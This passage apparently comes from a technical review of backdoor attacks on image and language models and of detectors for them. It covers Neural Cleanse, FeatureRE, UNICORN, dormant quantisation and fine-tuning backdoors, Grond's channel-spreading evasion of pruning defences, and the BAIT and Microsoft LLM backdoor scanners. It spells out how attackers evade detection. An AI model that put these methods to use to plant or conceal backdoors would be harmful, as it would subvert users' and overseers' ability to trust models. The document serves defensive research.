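Suppose a fifth of the defender's images show rain. The white square then succeeds on only about a fifth of the images, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the search rejects the real trigger and continues to a larger pattern. The inequality δ_t ≤ |T| no longer holds, because the trigger does not send all images to the target label. Searching separately for each pair of classes can find a trigger that works on only one class, but it doesn't help here because every class has both rainy and dry images.

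Ma and colleagues chose the white square because existing detectors find that kind of trigger most easily. They trained 20 models, half on traffic signs with rain as the feature and half on faces with eyeglasses, and ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each. It missed the backdoor every time, even though some of the defender's images had the required feature. The average anomaly index was between 1.55 and 1.72, depending on the setting. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) failed on the same tasks. MOTH, a repair method that reconstructs a trigger for selected pairs of classes, removed the backdoor from traffic-sign models whose training the attacker controlled, but their clean accuracy dropped to 47.4%.

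A detector called MM-BD, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor without reconstructing a trigger, did better at first, missing only three of ten models. The three it missed had somewhat lower attack success rates, around 92%. Ma and colleagues therefore trained ten new models with success rates of about 90%, and MM-BD missed them all, so an attacker can evade it by giving up a few percentage points of success.

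A defender who suspected rain could search using only rainy images, where the white square would again be an ordinary small trigger. But the feature could equally be fog, a hat or a facial expression, and the defender would need enough clean images of each.

### FeatureRE and the search for a common point in feature space

FeatureRE, which replaces the single neuron of ABS with a group, drops the requirement that the trigger be a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues split the model at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations, and the second part, B, turns the activations into a label. The search has two unknowns, a mask m that selects some of the activations and a neural network F that alters images. For each label y_t, it minimises

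ℓ(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y_t),

where a = A(x) are the activations for a clean image x, and t is the average of m · A(F(x)) over the defender's images.

Suppose the last layer has only four activations, and they are (2, 5, 0, 1) for some clean image. The mask selects the third, where images altered by F have an average activation of 9. FeatureRE forms the combination (2, 5, 9, 1) and checks whether B assigns the target label to it. A good solution must yield the target label for every clean image, whatever the other three activations are.

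The search has three limits. An altered image F(x) has to stay close to the original, because otherwise F could paint an airplane over it. The selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images. The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if forcing the selected activations to t produces the target label more than 80% of the time. Because this threshold is fixed, FeatureRE does not need one label to stand out from the others.

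FeatureRE assumes that the trigger's features act independently of all others, so once the selected activations have the right values, the model should output the target label regardless of what else is in the picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, including WaNet and one whose trigger is different for every image. In most triggered images, the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor had a similar overall level of activation, while clean images showed no such pattern. FeatureRE therefore still depends on a shortcut through a twentieth of a late layer, although the corresponding change in the pixels can be large and can vary from image to image.

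With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified an average of 93% of models correctly across six combinations of dataset and attack. Its accuracy fell noticeably with fewer images. It also fell when the search used an earlier layer, to 86.5% for the ninth convolutional layer. FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of the selected activations. In five repair tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

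The adaptive attack that cut its detection accuracy to 65% trained the model to make the trigger's features depend on the model's other features. This lowered clean accuracy to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary patch backdoor, and the attack success rate to 93.67%, compared with 99.98%. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that some loss of performance is unavoidable, because a model that mixes the two kinds of features will get either clean images or triggered ones wrong.

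Horizontal class backdoors cast some doubt on the argument. They depend on an ordinary feature by design, yet the backdoored traffic-sign model had a clean accuracy of 97.9%, against 98.2% without a backdoor. This does not refute the argument, because the early layers could merge the square and the rain into a single feature before the last layer, and FeatureRE might find that feature. It would still need a small image change that produces the merged feature in dry weather.

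### UNICORN and the search over representations

UNICORN comes from the same group and keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, but applies them after transforming the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t).

Here φ converts the image into another representation, m and t are the mask and pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula of Neural Cleanse. A trigger that is a faint wave across the whole image changes nearly every pixel, but a representation that lists the strength of each frequency can describe it with very few numbers, so a small mask is enough. The defender does not know in advance which representation will make the trigger small, so UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks while it searches for the mask and pattern.

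It minimises ℓ(f(x′), y_t), the usual loss for the target label, under four constraints. Converting an image to the new representation and back must closely reproduce the image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation. The altered image must score above 0.85 against the original on a standard measure of visual similarity, where identical images score 1. The fourth constraint is on the activations, because a search with this much freedom could otherwise find general transformations unrelated to the backdoor.

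UNICORN combines a small selected share of the altered image's activations, about a tenth by default, with the remaining activations from a different clean image, and requires the model to output the target label for this mixture too. To test the idea, Wang, Mei and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, kept the activations most sensitive to the trigger, and replaced the others with those of 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target label 95.32% of the time. In another experiment, removing the requirement reduced the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to about 65%.

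UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.60% of images across eight attacks and nine types of network. On one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's triggers worked on 92.40% of images for a patch, 61.90% for WaNet and 55.83% for a trigger that reduces the number of colour shades. UNICORN's worked on more than 99% in all three cases.

A search may also find a working trigger in a clean model, so a working trigger is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. The table therefore shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models each method detected, and how many of 20 clean ones it flagged. TABOR and K-arm refine Neural Cleanse, and DeepInspect uses a neural network to generate candidate triggers. The results come from the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers, which probably used the same models, since they report identical figures for TABOR and K-arm.

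| Method | Patch or other pixel pattern | Image filter | WaNet | Trigger that varies with the image | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | not tested | 1 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | not tested | 1 |

K-arm found every backdoor in the first column with no false alarms, so the newer methods have no advantage there. Their advantage on the other triggers is too large to be chance, but the difference between FeatureRE and UNICORN could be. The same group developed both methods and also ran the competing ones, so independent tests would be more useful than more precise figures.

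UNICORN relies on a weaker form of the shortcut assumption. It requires the trigger to be small in some representation that the two networks can learn, and a small share of the activations to be enough to produce the target label. Like FeatureRE, it searches for a change that works on whatever clean images the defender has, and neither paper tests a horizontal class backdoor.

### BTI-DBF and the separation of benign features

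FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor directly. BTI-DBF, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, first identifies the activations that the model needs for its ordinary work and looks for the backdoor in the rest. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a correction to the method, describes its two steps. The first finds a mask m over the activations a that minimises

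ℓ(B(m · a), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m) · a), y),

where y is the correct label of a clean image. The activations that the mask keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the remaining ones should be useless for that purpose. The second step searches for a change to the image that leaves the first group nearly as it was and moves the second group as far as possible.

Neither formula includes a target label, so in principle one search can replace a separate search for each label. The method also doesn't assume that the trigger is a small patch, but it does assume that the backdoor uses different activations from the ordinary features. If a model used the same activations for both, the second step would find nothing.

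*BAN* points out that the second step can miss a backdoor because the first formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. If every entry of the mask is 1, the kept group contains all the activations, and the model classifies the images as well as it would without a mask. The other group contains only zeros and is useless, as the formula requires. This mask satisfies both terms but leaves no activations in which to look for a backdoor. *BAN* found that the optimisation tends towards this solution. Correcting the first step solved the problem in its tests.

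Reconstruction can also fail in the second step. *REFINE* (2025) applied BTI-DBF to two CIFAR-10 models. BTI-DBF recovered the *BadNets* patch well, but its reconstruction of a trigger that blends a second image into the picture was very different from the original trigger. A reconstructed trigger can be used to train a network that removes triggers from incoming images. A network trained on the wrong trigger may damage the ordinary content of the picture and leave the real trigger in place. Neural Cleanse had the same difficulty when it pruned the wrong neurons in one of its original test models.

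### Backdoors that are dormant during the scan

All these searches examine the model in its current state. Customers often change a model before they use it, and an attacker can arrange for the backdoor to appear only after that change.

One common change is quantisation, which makes a model small enough for phones and other devices by converting its 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers. On the integer scale, weights of 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses this to build a model that behaves harmlessly at full precision but has a backdoor after rounding.

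They tested nine combinations of network and dataset, using a white 6×6-pixel square as the trigger. At full precision, the square worked on at most 1.04% of images, a rate that ordinary misclassification could explain. After conversion with TensorFlow Lite, Google's standard tool for this, the square worked on at least 98.79%. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

Neural Cleanse gave eight of the nine full-precision models an index below 2. It gave the ninth an index of 56.9 but suspected the wrong labels. The eight results are hardly errors, because the models did not yet respond to the square, so there was no working trigger to reconstruct. The results after conversion are more worrying, because the backdoor was then active and Neural Cleanse detected it in only four of the nine models. Ma and colleagues attribute the misses to the method's general instability,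 as it had also missed some of the backdoors before they were made dormant. ABS and MNTD also failed on the quantised models, probably because they were designed for full-precision weights.

Google's engineers confirmed that no adjustment to TensorFlow Lite would prevent the attack, which exploits rounding itself. But Ma and colleagues found that a simple precaution is to add random noise to the full-precision model before converting it.

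A backdoor can also stay dormant until the model is fine-tuned. Many developers start from a pretrained encoder, a network that somebody else has trained to turn images into useful features, and continue training it on their own images. Earlier backdoors of this kind often relied on the developer leaving part of the encoder unchanged. One had its success rate fall from 99% to zero when the developer fine-tuned every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that survives fine-tuning of the whole network. In one test, which adapted an encoder to classify satellite images, the trigger made the model answer "parking lot" for 0.01% of images before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards, with a clean accuracy of 92.87%.

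These rates include images that actually show parking lots. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class because of the trigger. The two rates are close when there are many classes but can be far apart when there are two. In a test on tissue samples with and without tumours, the ordinary rate was 91.94% and the stricter rate was 71.81%.

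The attacker also has to anticipate what the customer will use the encoder for. When Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for photographed digits and the customer fine-tuned it on handwritten ones, the stricter rate was only 0.04%.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of five satellite-image encoders as the attacker would release them. After fine-tuning, it flagged one of the five, but the true target was not among the five labels it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE, a trigger search for encoders, flagged none before or after fine-tuning. The backdoor's dormancy explains only the misses before fine-tuning. The later misses probably have more to do with the trigger, which is a faint pattern over the whole image.

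CLIP-Inspector, a more specialised search that Jin and colleagues adapted to this setting, did much better, flagging all five backdoored models based on CLIP. Its repair lowered the attack success rate to 2.15% while clean accuracy stayed at 95.07%. However, it works only on CLIP, so it can't be used on the satellite models above, which used a ResNet-50.

For those models, later training could partly undo even a repair that seemed to work. Jin and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and pruned the neurons that were least active on clean images. The attack success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 62%, too low for the model to be useful. Fine-tuning it again on clean images, as a customer would naturally do, restored clean accuracy to 92% but raised the attack success rate to 48%. A customer who scans or repairs a model therefore has to test it again after every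 later round of training or conversion.

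## Grond, a backdoor spread over many channels

Channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) can remove a backdoor only if the channels that carry it have unusually large weights for their layer. Xu, Koffas, Zhuoran Liu and Stjepan Picek built Grond, an attack designed to violate that condition, and presented it at the security conference CCS in October 2025. A supplier who controls the training teaches the network a faint trigger that borrows features of the target class, while keeping any single channel from standing out. On CIFAR-10, the trigger changes each colour value by at most about 3% of its range, which people do not notice.

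Rescaling the weights after training would also hide the channels from CLP, but the backdoor would still depend on the same few channels, and a defence that ignores scale could find them. Grond instead spreads the backdoor over many channels.

### Why an outlier test misses a spread pathway

CLP disables a channel if its score exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. Suppose that a layer has K channels, that m of them carry the backdoor and have the score a + d, and that all the others have the score a. The mean is a + d·m/K, so each backdoor channel lies d·(K − m)/K above it. The standard deviation is d·√(m·(K − m))/K. Dividing the first by the second gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

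√((K − m)/m).

The difference d has cancelled out, so making the backdoor channels larger does not make them easier to find. With u = 3, CLP disables them only if (K − m)/m is greater than 9, that is, if they make up less than a tenth of the layer. In a layer with 64 channels, six backdoor channels lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, and CLP disables all six. Seven lie only 2.85 above it, and CLP disables none, even if their weights are a thousand times larger than the rest. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, which has 512 channels, CLP can disable the backdoor channels if there are 51 of them, but not if there are 52.

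In real layers, ordinary channels also differ from each other, which usually helps the attacker by increasing the standard deviation. If the ordinary scores have a standard deviation of s and the backdoor channels lie 5s above their average, five backdoor channels out of 64 are enough to escape, because they lie only about 2.8 of the whole layer's standard deviations above its average. Differences among the backdoor channels can help the defender, since the highest-scoring one may still cross the threshold and the backdoor may not work without it. The calculation also covers only one layer, but the trigger's effect has to pass through all of them.

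A better statistic would solve this simple form of the problem. The median and the median distance from it, which Neural Cleanse uses, barely move until the outliers approach half of the layer, so seven very large channels out of 64 would be obvious. But spreading the backdoor over more channels also reduces how much each one has to contribute. If the trigger has to raise the target label's score by 12, one channel can contribute all 12, or sixty channels can contribute 0.2 each. With sixty, every channel may stay within the ordinary range, and then no outlier test will find them.

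### Results against nine repairs

Xu and Koffas trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Grond is a clean-label attack, so the poisoned images all came from the target class, and they made up half of it. The trigger worked on 98.04% of images before repair and on 87.89% after CLP. In the same experiments, CLP cut the success rates of nine of twelve older attacks to below 10%.

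Xu and Koffas also tested three other pruning methods and five methods that continue training the model. CLP used no data, and the others used 1% or 5% of the training images. The last column of the table shows how many of the twelve older attacks still worked on more than 60% of images, their threshold for counting an attack as having survived.

| Repair | How it works | Clean accuracy | Grond's attack success rate | Older attacks that survived |
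|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.43% | 98.04% | 12 |
| Fine-pruning | Disables neurons that are inactive on clean images, then retrains | 93.09% | 99.73% | 7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Disables neurons that cause errors when disturbed | 91.43% | 94.01% | 1 |
| CLP | Disables channels with unusually large weights | 93.29% | 87.89% | 2 |
| RNP | Makes the model forget and relearn clean images to expose backdoor neurons | 91.83% | 85.22% | 1 |
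| Ordinary fine-tuning | Continues training on clean images | 91.75% | 94.28% | 5 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes in a way that corrects unusually large weights | 92.02% | 80.07% | 0 |
| I-BAU | Trains against image changes that mislead the model | 90.39% | 93.92% | 2 |
| FST | Fine-tunes towards features unlike those of the original model | 93.27% | 99.92% | 2 |
| BTI-DBF | Trains the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger | 91.88% | 99.00% | 4 |

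The difference between Grond and older attacks is clearest against FT-SAM. After this defense, none of the twelve older attacks worked on more than 24% of images, but Grond still worked on 80%. Like CLP, FT-SAM relies on the backdoor having produced a few large weights.

Poisoning fewer images weakened the attack only slightly. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, the trigger worked on 92.91% of images before CLP and 86.82% after. On German traffic signs, the rates were 95.36% and 93.19%.

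After CLP, the success rate of Narcissus, whose trigger also imitates the target class, was about ten percentage points higher than Grond's, although Narcissus only needs to poison data and makes no attempt to spread the backdoor. Grond was more consistent, and after the five kinds of fine-tuning it still worked on an average of 93.44% of images, compared with 64.19% for Narcissus.

### Separating the trigger from the spreading

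Both the trigger and the spreading could explain why Grond survives. To test the trigger, Xu and Koffas replaced it with other equally faint patterns. Random noise worked on only 1.28% of images, even with no repair. Patterns computed separately for each image worked on 69.33% before CLP and 46.63% after. Grond's single pattern, which it uses for every image, did far better both before and after CLP. A faint trigger apparently has to use something the network already recognises.

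A pattern that resembles the target class might also fool a clean model, so it is unclear whether Grond is a backdoor at all. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to small malicious changes by including them in its training. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 3.82% to 62.24%, but the trigger still worked on 89.69% of images. General vulnerability to small changes therefore explains little of the attack's success in that model. Testing the same pattern on a model trained without poisoned data would have answered the question more directly.

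To test the effect of the spreading, Xu and Koffas removed it and kept the trigger. On ResNet-18, both CLP and FT-SAM then stopped the attack. AdvDoor, one of the twelve older attacks, also suggests that the spreading matters. In these experiments it had the same trigger and target class as Grond but no spreading, and CLP reduced its success rate to 6.13% and FT-SAM to 1.23%. The two attacks may differ in other ways, but the gap between their success rates is very large.

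The result was different on InceptionNeXt, the newer network on which CLP had already done badly. The table shows attack success rates for this network on CIFAR-10.

| Version of Grond | No repair | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spreading | 96.81% | 96.57% | 2.37% |
| With spreading | 96.86% | 96.87% | 92.02% |

On this network, FT-SAM removed the backdoor only when the attacker had not spread it, which is evidence that spreading works. CLP failed in both cases, so its failure is not evidence of this.

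The same caution applies to the results on ImageNet200, for which Xu and Koffas also used InceptionNeXt. Grond worked on 93.83% of images after CLP and 95.05% after FT-SAM, but AdvDoor, which does not spread its backdoor over many channels, worked on 100% and 98.90%. FT-SAM may also have been at a disadvantage in this test, because Xu and Koffas shortened its training after its default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%.

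Xu and Koffas also added the spreading step to the older attacks and repaired the models with adversarial neuron pruning. The step considerably helped several attacks, including the BadNets patch, the blended image and Narcissus. It did little for WaNet and two other attacks with barely visible triggers. Xu and Koffas suspect that a very small change to the image needs a few strong internal features to have any effect, which makes the backdoor hard to spread. Grond's trigger is also faint, but it probably avoids this problem because ordinary training has already made the network sensitive to features of the target class.

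### Pruning by someone who knows the trigger

CLP might fail only because weights are a poor way to identify the channels that matter. To test this, Xu and Koffas also pruned channels by their trigger-activated change, which only someone with the trigger can calculate.

Disabling the channels that changed most removed the *BadNets* patch backdoor and left clean accuracy high. For Grond, no threshold removed the backdoor without also lowering clean accuracy. In the last convolutional layer, a few of the 512 channels stood out in the *BadNets* model, but hardly any did in the Grond model. This is the most direct evidence that Grond's backdoor uses the same channels the network relies on for clean inputs. It also means that a more accurate Lipschitz bound would not have made CLP effective against Grond.

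A defender who had the trigger could still try to repair the model by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels and retraining, as Neural Cleanse does with its reconstructed trigger. The trigger-activated change depends on the scale of each channel's output, so a measure that corrects for scale might separate the channels better.

Adversarial neuron pruning corrects for scale, but it left Grond's attack success rate at 94.01%, compared with 28.83% for AdvDoor. Neither large weights nor a strong reaction to noise identified Grond's channels.

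### Detection in 20 models

A customer who cannot repair the model could still reject it. Xu and Koffas trained 20 ResNet-18 models with Grond at each of three poisoning rates and ran five trigger searches on them. The table shows how many models each search flagged.

| Detector | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tabor | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |
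| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UNICORN | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse's detection rate of five out of 20 is poor, and some of those five could be false alarms, since the table has no clean models for comparison. *TARE* (2026) ran backdoor defences on never-poisoned counterparts of backdoored models, and Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of the 11 trained with one particular learning schedule. That figure does not carry over to Grond, because the false alarm rate depends on the network and its training. Still, without a clean control, the five flags are weak evidence of detection.

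The zeros for FeatureRE and UNICORN are more surprising, because both searches were built for triggers that are not simple patches. Xu and Koffas suggest that FeatureRE relies too heavily on the trigger's features being separate from ordinary ones, which is not the case in Grond. When they separated out the activations needed for ordinary classification, the remaining ones indicated a backdoor much less clearly in Grond than in WaNet. The same was true of AdvDoor and Narcissus, however, so this may be due more to the trigger than to spreading the backdoor over many channels.

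UNICORN scored zero for a different reason. Xu and Koffas report that it tended to name every class as a target, even in models trained only on clean data, so it failed to distinguish one label from another rather than overlooking something suspicious. In the original tests, UNICORN had flagged only one of 20 clean models, so the retest result may also reflect a difference in set-up.

Xu and Koffas also tested two detectors that examine incoming images while the model is in use. One of them, IBD-PSC, had an AUC of 0.9996 for the *BadNets* patch. For Grond, its AUC was 0.57 with 5% of the training images poisoned and 0.06 with 1%. The second figure is far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing because the detector almost always rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the rule would give an AUC of about 0.94 but would miss the *BadNets* patch. A defender who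 flagged both unusually high and unusually low scores might do better than these results suggest, but Xu and Koffas did not test this.

### Where defences still worked

Grond requires control over training. Xu and Koffas tried to get the same effect without changing the training, by choosing the poisoned images more carefully. Their best version worked on 90.78% of images before CLP but only 5.84% after it. So far, only a malicious supplier has managed to spread a backdoor over many channels, though one failed attempt doesn't prove that a data poisoner can't. Narcissus, which only poisons data, survives CLP in another way.

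The type of network also made a difference. In tests with four other architectures, at least one repair was fairly effective on three of them:

- On VGG16, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate from 95.31% to 14.53% when the attacker had used a ResNet-18 to compute the trigger. When the attacker had used a VGG16, the trigger still worked on 76.51% of images.
- On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced it to 23.88% or 16.91%, depending on the network used for the trigger.
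- On a small InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM reduced it to 2.17% and FST to 3.82% with a trigger from ResNet-18. With a trigger from the same type of network, both left it above 90%.

A supplier knows the architecture and can compute the trigger for it, so the higher figures for VGG16 and InceptionNeXt are the relevant ones. DenseNet121 is an exception. A customer could also try several repairs in turn, but Xu and Koffas report each one separately.

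In a version of Grond that changes the labels of the poisoned images, the trigger worked on every image before repair but gave erratic results afterward. With 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the training set poisoned, it worked on 0%, 46.97% and 99.04% of images after FT-SAM. After CLP, the figures were 100%, 40.83% and 97.03%, with no consistent trend. Because the results vary this much, a difference of a few points between two repairs in the main results means little.

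Xu and Koffas also adapted the attack to transformers, which process images with attention heads instead of convolutional channels. CLP's score does not apply to attention heads, so they used a comparable measure for each head. After three kinds of fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on at least 85% of images in every transformer they tested. However, the CIFAR-10 transformers had clean accuracies of only 79% to 83%, which might be enough for a customer to reject them. The ImageNet200 transformers had clean accuracies of 75% to 86%, closer to the convolutional network's 81%.

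All of these models classify images, and the tests add the trigger to digital files. The tests don't measure whether a pattern this faint would survive being printed and photographed, which an attack on a real stop sign would depend on.

### Defences published since

Researchers have mostly tested later defences against older attacks, so the evidence for the resistance that Xu and Koffas measured still comes from their own tests. Dunnett and colleagues, writing a month before the conference but eight months after Grond first appeared online, used eight attacks in their comparison but not Grond. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) used ten in its main tests, including Narcissus, but also left out Grond. In its comparison of eight defences, *TARE* used the *BadNets* patch, WaNet and one other older attack. Even Abad and colleagues, a group that includes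 all four of Grond's inventors, ran their experiments with five other attacks.

One of the newer defences is interesting here because it does not look for individual channels. Iwahana and colleagues work with the layer just before the final classification, where each image x_i has a list of activations h_i. For every label k, they calculate the smallest shift s_k that moves all the defender's clean images to that label when they add it to the activations:

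minimise ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other label j.

Here w_k and w_j are the weights the final layer uses to compute the scores of labels k and j. Neural Cleanse addresses the same problem for pixels, but in this layer the problem has a single best solution that a standard solver can find. If one label needs an unusually small shift, the method treats that label as the target and trains the model to give the correct label even after the shift.

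In clean CIFAR-10 models, the easiest label was 1.48 standard deviations below the average. In models with six kinds of backdoor, the target label was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average, beyond the threshold of 2. After the repair, the triggers worked on an average of 2.43% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%.

Spreading a backdoor over many channels might not defeat this test. Suppose the shift has to raise the target's score by 12 and every channel has a weight of 1. A shift in one channel has length 12, whereas a shift of 0.2 in each of sixty channels has length 0.2 × √60, or about 1.5. Because spreading the change shortens the whole shift, a pathway that is undetectable in any single channel could make the target label stand out more. This would help detection only if Grond makes the target easier to reach in this layer. Its trigger relies on features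 that the network already uses for the target class, so the required shift might be no smaller than in a clean model. Iwahana and colleagues cite Grond as an example of making a backdoor stealthier inside the network, but their main experiments do not include it.

The test also has CLP's statistical weakness, because it measures outliers with the mean and standard deviation. The formula for channels also applies to labels. With ten labels, two equally easy targets would each lie √(8/2) = 2 standard deviations below the mean, and neither would cross the threshold. An attacker who spread the backdoor over two labels as well as many channels might therefore escape detection, unless the defender replaced the mean with the median.

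## Trigger reconstruction in language models

The searches described so far change an image and check which label the model assigns. Both steps are harder with a language model, whose input and output are text. A search can't adjust words gradually as it can pixel values, and it has no fixed set of labels to check.

### Tokens cannot change gradually

A language model splits text into tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. For example, one small model splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Gradient descent can make a pixel slightly yellower, but it can't change a token in small steps because there are no tokens in between, such as one partway from "ledger" to "record".

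A search can get around this by blending tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the search can start from, say, 60% "ledger" and 40% "record" and adjust the percentages gradually. The result is useful only if it ends up close to a real token. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two such methods, DBS and PICCOLO. DBS pushes the blend towards a single token during the search. PICCOLO takes the words with the most weight in the blend and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. This test applies the shortcut assumption to words.

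Such methods worked well on text models with narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The Purdue-led team that developed both had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 in five text rounds of TrojAI, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds. Trigger reconstruction can therefore work on text even though tokens are discrete.

In text, however, the size of a trigger is much less useful for detecting a backdoor. Neural Cleanse looks for one label with an abnormally small trigger, but in text a single ordinary word is often enough to change the output. For example, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that "magnificent" legitimately pushes a model towards the answer "positive". The method in that paper has to exclude such words from its search. Attackers also have little reason to keep a trigger short. In one set of TrojAI language models, the triggers were random sentences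 of 5 to 20 words.

### No list of targets to search

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a label is any text the attacker might want it to produce. Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *BAIT* (2025) that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible seven-token targets.

Shen and colleagues also searched for the trigger and the target together, looking for an addition to the prompt that makes the model give the same answer to every question. On a model with a known backdoor, four optimisation methods all got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Each new target token adds another goal, and changing the trigger to meet it can undo progress on earlier ones. In a larger test, five existing methods they adapted in this way had an average AUC of 0.61.

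A backdoor's target can be a behaviour rather than a fixed text, such as writing insecure code or agreeing with whatever the user believes. The trigger can also be a meaning instead of a specific phrase. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming the defender already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods found the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

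### BAIT, a search for the attacker's target

BAIT searches for the target text rather than the trigger. It exploits the fact that language models write one token at a time, and that each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information". The model learns that "Click" follows the trigger, but it also learns that "this" follows "Click", and so on. A defender who puts "Click" after a harmless prompt may therefore get the rest of the target without the trigger.

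Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model produces the t-th token of the target, given the target's earlier tokens and an arbitrary prompt. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m the length of the target, and V the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the whole target a probability of α on poisoned examples and the correct answer a probability of β on clean ones. The last term in the denominator accounts for clean examples that happen to continue the same way, and dividing by V makes it tiny. With 1% of the examples poisoned, a target of ten tokens, α = 0.8 and β = 0.15, the bound is still 0.78 for the tenth token.

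The derivation assumes that the target text never occurs in clean data, which is doubtful for targets that begin with common words. One of the test models had a target that began "We have kidnapped you". Averaged over 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" a probability of 0.17, so a search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. Shen and colleagues attribute this error to the small sample, because the probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts.

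BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer and averages the model's predictions over 20 harmless prompts. If one next token is clearly the most probable, BAIT adds it to the sequence. If several have similar probabilities, it checks one step further along each, and if none stands out, it drops the candidate. A sequence's score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT flags the model as backdoored if the best score exceeds 0.9. The defender needs the 20 prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights.

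Shen and colleagues tested 153 models, including three commercial models accessible only through OpenAI's service. The average AUC across six types of attack was 0.98. BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's round for large language models, and again, without any tuning, when the organisers revised the test set.

BAIT did less well when Microsoft researchers retested it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates of 92%, 77% and 43% for three families of backdoored models, and BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. These rates are best treated as approximate, because they fit 13, 13 and 7 models but the paper lists 12, 12 and 6. BAIT often scored some other text higher than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which text looked malicious. This resembles the problem of natural triggers in images, since a language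 model may also complete a harmless stock phrase the same way after every prompt.

BAIT keeps the shortcut assumption but applies it to the output, where one token is enough to make the model generate the whole target. In *ConfGuard* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related sign called "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model's confidence is abnormally high and steady while it writes its target. Neither sign necessarily appears if the answer varies with the question. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an attacker with a fixed target must change a large share of the training data to evade BAIT, which can weaken the attack or the model. But the survey adds that BAIT does not apply to a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because each request gets a different answer.

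### Microsoft's scanner, a search through leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the model's own output to narrow the search for the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned examples contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can reproduce it. The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message and generates text under 510 different settings for choosing each next token. It then collects the character strings that recur in the output and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

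To rank the candidates, the scanner places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts and computes

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div,

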